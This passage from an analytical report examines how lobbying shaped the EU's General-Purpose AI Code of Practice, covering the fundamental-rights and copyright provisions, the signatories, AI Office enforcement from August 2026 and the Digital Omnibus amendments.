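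The negotiators replied that the chairs had confused two questions. High-impact capabilities help decide which models the stricter rules cover. Once a model is covered, they argued, its provider must assess all the systemic risks it poses, including those to fundamental rights. They also cited Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which mentions harmful bias and discrimination when describing systemic risks.

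Neither reading is clearly right. The wording of the definition supports the chairs' reading, because "specific to the high-impact capabilities" describes the risk, not the model. The negotiators quoted only the later part of the sentence, where fundamental rights appear. But the recital is hard to reconcile with a reading under which discrimination rarely counts. The negotiators' memory of what they meant is also useful evidence, though a court would give more weight to the text. They overstated their case when they called the assessment "entirely voluntary", since the third draft still required it under the two conditions.

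CDT's argument works even if the chairs were right about the definition. It argued that greater capability can make bias worse, so at least some discrimination is specific to high-impact capabilities. It cited research on prejudice against African American English, in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers.

CDT's reply to the argument about other laws is even stronger. The AI Act's main duties on AI systems apply only to certain uses, such as those it classes as high-risk, so a product built on a systemic-risk model may fall outside them. Even where they apply, a downstream provider has to deal only with risks it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own system or by supplying adequate technical information. It may be unable to remove a bias that comes from the model, and the Code would give it little information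 about the training data. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

Model providers can't prevent every discriminatory decision. A bank that uses a model to assess loans, for example, knows far more about its customers than the model's developer does. That is a reason to share the duty between the two companies rather than remove it from the developer.

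The weakest argument was the one based on existing company frameworks. The civil society signatories replied that only one of the frameworks cited in the explainer seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. Starting from these frameworks may well make compliance easier, but it also lets the companies' earlier choices influence which risks the Code covers. The Ada Lovelace Institute saw considerable value in turning such practices into a shared standard, but noted that the draft largely drew on what companies were already doing.

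### How far lobbying explains the changes

The timing fits the critics' account but doesn't prove that companies influenced the text. Companies criticized the second draft in early 2025, and in March the chairs published a text that met several of their demands. The chairs might have made the same changes anyway, or because somebody else asked for them.

The Act's definition alone cannot explain the change on discrimination. The chairs had already listed "specific to high-impact capabilities" among their criteria in the second draft, but still put discrimination on the mandatory list. Something led them to apply the criterion more strictly between December and March.

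Lobbying is one possible cause, but there are others. The chairs warned in December that they had been short of time and that significant changes were likely. The AI Office, which gave them legal advice, wrote in a note to the second draft that the list of risks might belong in the Office's own guidelines, because all providers needed a uniform reading of systemic risk. The Office may have pressed for a stricter reading for reasons unrelated to Google or Microsoft.

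The case that lobbying weakened the drafts is somewhat stronger for the measure on datasets. The companies had complained about this measure specifically, and the only reasons Peukert and Castets-Renard gave in their introductory note for narrowing it were simplicity and clarity. A question about robots.txt is simpler to answer than one about copyright status, but it leaves out most of what a rights holder would want to know.

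By contrast, the change to the lawful access measure is evidence against lobbying as the cause. The second draft asked providers to make reasonable and proportionate efforts to ensure that they had lawful access to protected works, and the companies objected. In the third draft, the chairs replaced this with a promise not to circumvent technical barriers such as paywalls when crawling the web. COMMUNIA (2025), from a group that does not sell AI models, also welcomed the change, arguing that the old wording risked creating a conflicting interpretation of EU copyright law. The group's earlier post on the second draft described the measure as among the most contested in that round.

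The chairs received 336 written submissions on the second draft and often cited "stakeholder feedback" to justify changes, but they didn't say in their notes which stakeholders had asked for what. Readers therefore can't tell whether the chairs made a change in response to one company, a group of member states or a majority of those who wrote in.

The companies' threats not to sign may have mattered as much as any particular paper. The civil society signatories feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". This is plausible, but no chair has confirmed it.

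Pressure on the Code continued after the third draft. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, calling the Code excessively burdensome and urging a pause in implementing the AI Act, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The complaint came from a government rather than the companies, but it suggests that the March changes had not satisfied the Code's most powerful opponents.

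## What did the final Code contain, and what happened to the complaints?

The European Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. It partly met the complaints about fundamental rights but did not resolve the main copyright complaints. Most of the largest American model providers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only one chapter. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties behind the Code, and so far it appears to have used that power only to demand information.

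### The last weeks of lobbying

American companies kept pressing for a lighter text after the US government sent a letter about the Code in April 2025. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* summarises the letter as calling the Code anti-innovation. Six US firms met a commissioner's adviser and asked for the simplest possible text. Their request was normal lobbying, but it is hard to judge without more detail, because simplifying a code can mean removing duplicate paperwork or removing duties.

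Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati made a more serious accusation on 30 June. Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until he retired that year, and Oueslati worked on AI governance at the think tank The Future Society. They wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". If so, the Commission departed from its own procedure, under which all participants received each draft. They didn't name the companies, cite a document or say how they knew, so readers can't check their sources, though Nemitz may well have had good ones in the Commission.

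Like the civil society critics, they thought companies gained leverage by threatening not to sign, because some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by whether large technology companies signed it. They cited Meta's refusal, announced in February 2025, as proof that signing had little to do with the content. But Meta had left room to sign if the text changed, so its refusal looks more like bargaining.

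Nemitz and Oueslati also thought the Commission had less reason to give way than it seemed to believe, because companies that refused to sign would still be bound by the AI Act and would have to do more work to prove compliance in their own way. Law firms and think tanks broadly agreed. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warned of closer scrutiny for companies that didn't follow the Code, and interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* called the Code the practical pathway for most providers.

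The argument is right about the law, but the practical problem is larger than it implies. If several major providers had refused, the AI Office would have had to judge each company's own methods separately. Even a year later, its evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Nemitz and Oueslati also suggested that the Commission could make the Code the official standard without the companies' signatures, but the 2026 amendment to the Act later removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity.

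### The complaints against the final text

| Complaint about the third draft | Text of 10 July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination is missing from the list of mandatory risks | The list has the same four types of risk | Left standing |
| Other risks to fundamental rights are only for "potential consideration" | Providers must consider them when identifying risks, but can rule them out | Partly met |
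| The manipulation risk no longer covers elections | The definition mentions harm to democratic processes, but not elections | Partly met |
| Whistleblower protection is too weak | A ban on retaliation appears only as an example of a healthy risk culture | Mostly left standing |
| The check on third-party datasets is too narrow | There is no check | Left standing |
| Crawlers need only avoid piracy sites that authorities have recognised | The limit remains, but the duty to exclude those sites is firm | Partly met |
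| Providers need only make reasonable efforts against infringing outputs | Providers must build in safeguards, but no measure covers memorisation | Partly met |
| Publishing a summary of the copyright policy is voluntary | It is still voluntary | Left standing |

Critics also largely succeeded in keeping independent assessment. *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the chairs made external evaluation mandatory despite earlier talk of removing it. A provider that uses either of the two exceptions must justify it to the AI Office. Evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider.

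### Fundamental rights

Every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess the same four risks as in the third draft: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

For everything else, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, set out a separate process. A provider takes three steps:

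1. It lists risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic. It has to draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. The chapter names "discriminatory bias" as one possible source.
3. It decides which of the listed risks are systemic.

If the provider decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must develop scenarios, test the model and determine whether the risk is acceptable, as it would for cyberattacks. Otherwise, it does not have to assess discrimination any further.

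This is stricter than the third draft because the provider must start by considering fundamental rights. It must also take account of information from the AI Office and the Act's scientific panel, so a regulator worried about discrimination can raise it. But the chairs kept their disputed reading of the law, which treats being specific to high-impact capabilities as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk. A company can therefore still use this condition to drop discrimination at the third step.

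The AI Office can later ask for a record of that decision. Under the rules on serious incidents, signatories must also report breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, and consider those incidents when they next identify risks. This safeguard helps only after somebody has suffered harm and linked it to the model. Making that link can be difficult for a person who has lost a job or a loan to an automated decision.

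### Copyright

The most important copyright complaint, about datasets from third parties, had the least success. The second draft included a due diligence check by providers, the third reduced it to a question about robots.txt, and the final text has no provision on these datasets. The lawyers cited by Digital Watch called this a practical blind spot that could let unlawful material enter training data undetected. A provider whose own crawler avoids pirate sites could still buy or download a dataset that someone else took from those sites.

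The rules for crawlers are firmer. According to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must respect paywalls and exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the European Economic Area recognise as persistent commercial-scale infringers. An EU website is to link to the authorities' lists, so a company can't easily claim it didn't know which sites to exclude. However, crawlers can still use a pirate site until a court or public authority recognises it as an infringer, as the Swedish rights holders had feared. Signatories must also obey robots.txt and other appropriate machine-readable opt-outs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*.

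The change on infringing outputs is harder to classify. COMMUNIA points out that the final version drops the measure on memorisation and instead requires signatories to use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent infringing outputs. The new wording is stronger in that it applies even if the infringement is not repeated. But it still allows companies to let a model memorise a book and then filter its output, which does not help an author who objects to the copying itself.

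### What the public can see

Signatories must give the AI Office their full safety framework, which describes how they manage systemic risks, and a report on each model by the time they release it. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions that include when little has changed or a replacement is due within a month. Industry had asked to avoid six-monthly reports, but the final text requires these updates.

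The public gets much less, because signatories have to publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how to get around a model's protections would help attackers. But the company initially decides what is necessary, and outsiders can't easily challenge that decision without seeing the full report.

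NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission* notes that the Code only encourages providers to publish a summary of their copyright policy. The Act itself requires a summary of training content.

In October 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the inquiry into a possible gap between the Act and the Code on energy use. In *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), the Ombudsman urged the Commission to carry out the Act's aims on energy data, but cannot compel it to do so.

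### Who signed

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance. By April 2026 the Commission had listed 28 full signatories. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. Many of the others are small companies.

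Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta, Apple and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta had made a similar argument against the second draft, and the concessions since then did not persuade it to sign.

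Google signed with reservations. It said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer than the first to supporting Europe's "innovation and economic goals". This supports the critics' case, because one of the main lobbyists thought the text had moved in its direction. But Google still worried about departures from EU copyright law, steps that would slow approvals, and requirements that could expose trade secrets.

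The trade association CCIA Europe was more hostile. Its *AI Act* (2025) called the Code a "disproportionate burden", objected to external evaluations, and said signatories would be at a disadvantage. It also said the copyright section "has worsened", citing complaint handling, requirements for search engines and vague plans for new opt-out methods. The objections about search engines and opt-outs may be fair, but complaint handling was already in the second and third drafts.

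CCIA's claim that signatories are at a disadvantage also contradicts the view that refusing to sign would hurt a company. Which view is right depends mainly on enforcement. If the AI Office rarely checks how companies comply, signing brings extra duties for little benefit, but if it checks often, non-signatories have to defend methods the regulator has not approved in advance.

### Enforcement since August 2026

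The Commission gained the power to enforce model providers' duties on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 2027 as the date when the rules become enforceable for older models that were already on the market.

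The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened a complaint tool and separate channels for whistleblowers and downstream providers. These let outsiders report problems, which matters because the Code leaves so much of the assessment to the companies.

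Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF* describes two sets of questions, the first of which went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how they stopped people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave external evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. The questions followed several cybersecurity incidents at leading laboratories.

The second set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A year after the duty began, many developers had given only sketchy information about their training data, or none. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine. According to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), Virkkunen said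 the Commission was ready to take all the steps needed to make companies comply.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of this work. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents, asking how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

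*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French group CeSIA called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The warning applies directly to fundamental rights, where the regulator may have to decide whether a company had good reason to rule out a risk.

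As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or ordered a model off the market. It has not revised the Code either. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk and includes a checklist. It is guidance on the existing text and does not reopen the disputes over discrimination or copyright.

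### Companies as "co-stewards"

In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, published in the journal Internet Policy Review in August 2026, Alvaro Oleart and Flores Moleón place the Code in a wider pattern. They argue that technology platforms are becoming "co-stewards of regulation", meaning that companies help run the system meant to control them by defining standards, providing infrastructure and monitoring their own compliance.

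They looked for the shared vision of AI behind the EU's rules by comparing ethics guidelines written by a Commission expert group in 2019, the AI Act, and the final Code. They read each document closely and sorted passages under eight headings, including the future it treats as desirable, the risks it recognises and the bodies it makes responsible. They concluded that the Code turns ethical aims into paperwork, so that a model counts as trustworthy if its developer can document it.

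The critics' best evidence is that signatories write their own safety frameworks and set their own criteria for acceptable risk. These are real powers, and signatories have much the same control over the process for identifying other risks. The critics are less persuasive when they emphasize that companies must assign responsibilities and appoint risk officers. Safety laws commonly put such duties on the company that makes a product, because that company is the one that can change the product.

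The method can show how the finished texts divide responsibility, but not why, because Oleart and Flores Moleón did not trace changes between drafts or interview the drafters. The study therefore can't establish whether lobbying produced a particular clause. They acknowledge that the three documents differ greatly in legal importance. They cite Corporate Europe Observatory for lobbying spending, so the study isn't independent support for the group's figures.

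### The Digital Omnibus

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have since made the same argument about the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the Commission proposed in November 2025. In January 2026 they claimed that the Commission had adopted key messages from large technology companies. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited the companies to reply, but Google, Meta and Microsoft did not, according to its *EU* page on the dispute.

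One of the package's two parts, the amendments to the AI Act, is already law. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned AI systems that generate sexual content without the consent of the person shown. The amendments did not delay enforcement against model providers, which began on schedule.

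The data-protection part is still under negotiation. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Vranken and Duffy, 2026) describes how governments in the Council tried to undo some of the Commission's proposals during the Cypriot presidency, then restored many of them during the Irish one. Vranken and Duffy obtained a March 2026 email in which a Meta lobbyist told a Danish official that he had heard about the attempted reversal and asked for time to discuss it.

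The email shows that Meta was following the negotiations closely and had a contact it could approach, but not that the official did anything in response. Vranken and Duffy also found many of the companies' main arguments in the Irish text, much as they had matched lobbying papers with drafts of the Code. But Germany supported weaker rules too, and its digital minister had already said publicly that AI should get the training data it needs. The Council approved its position in October 2026 and must still reach agreement with the European Parliament before any of these changes can become law.
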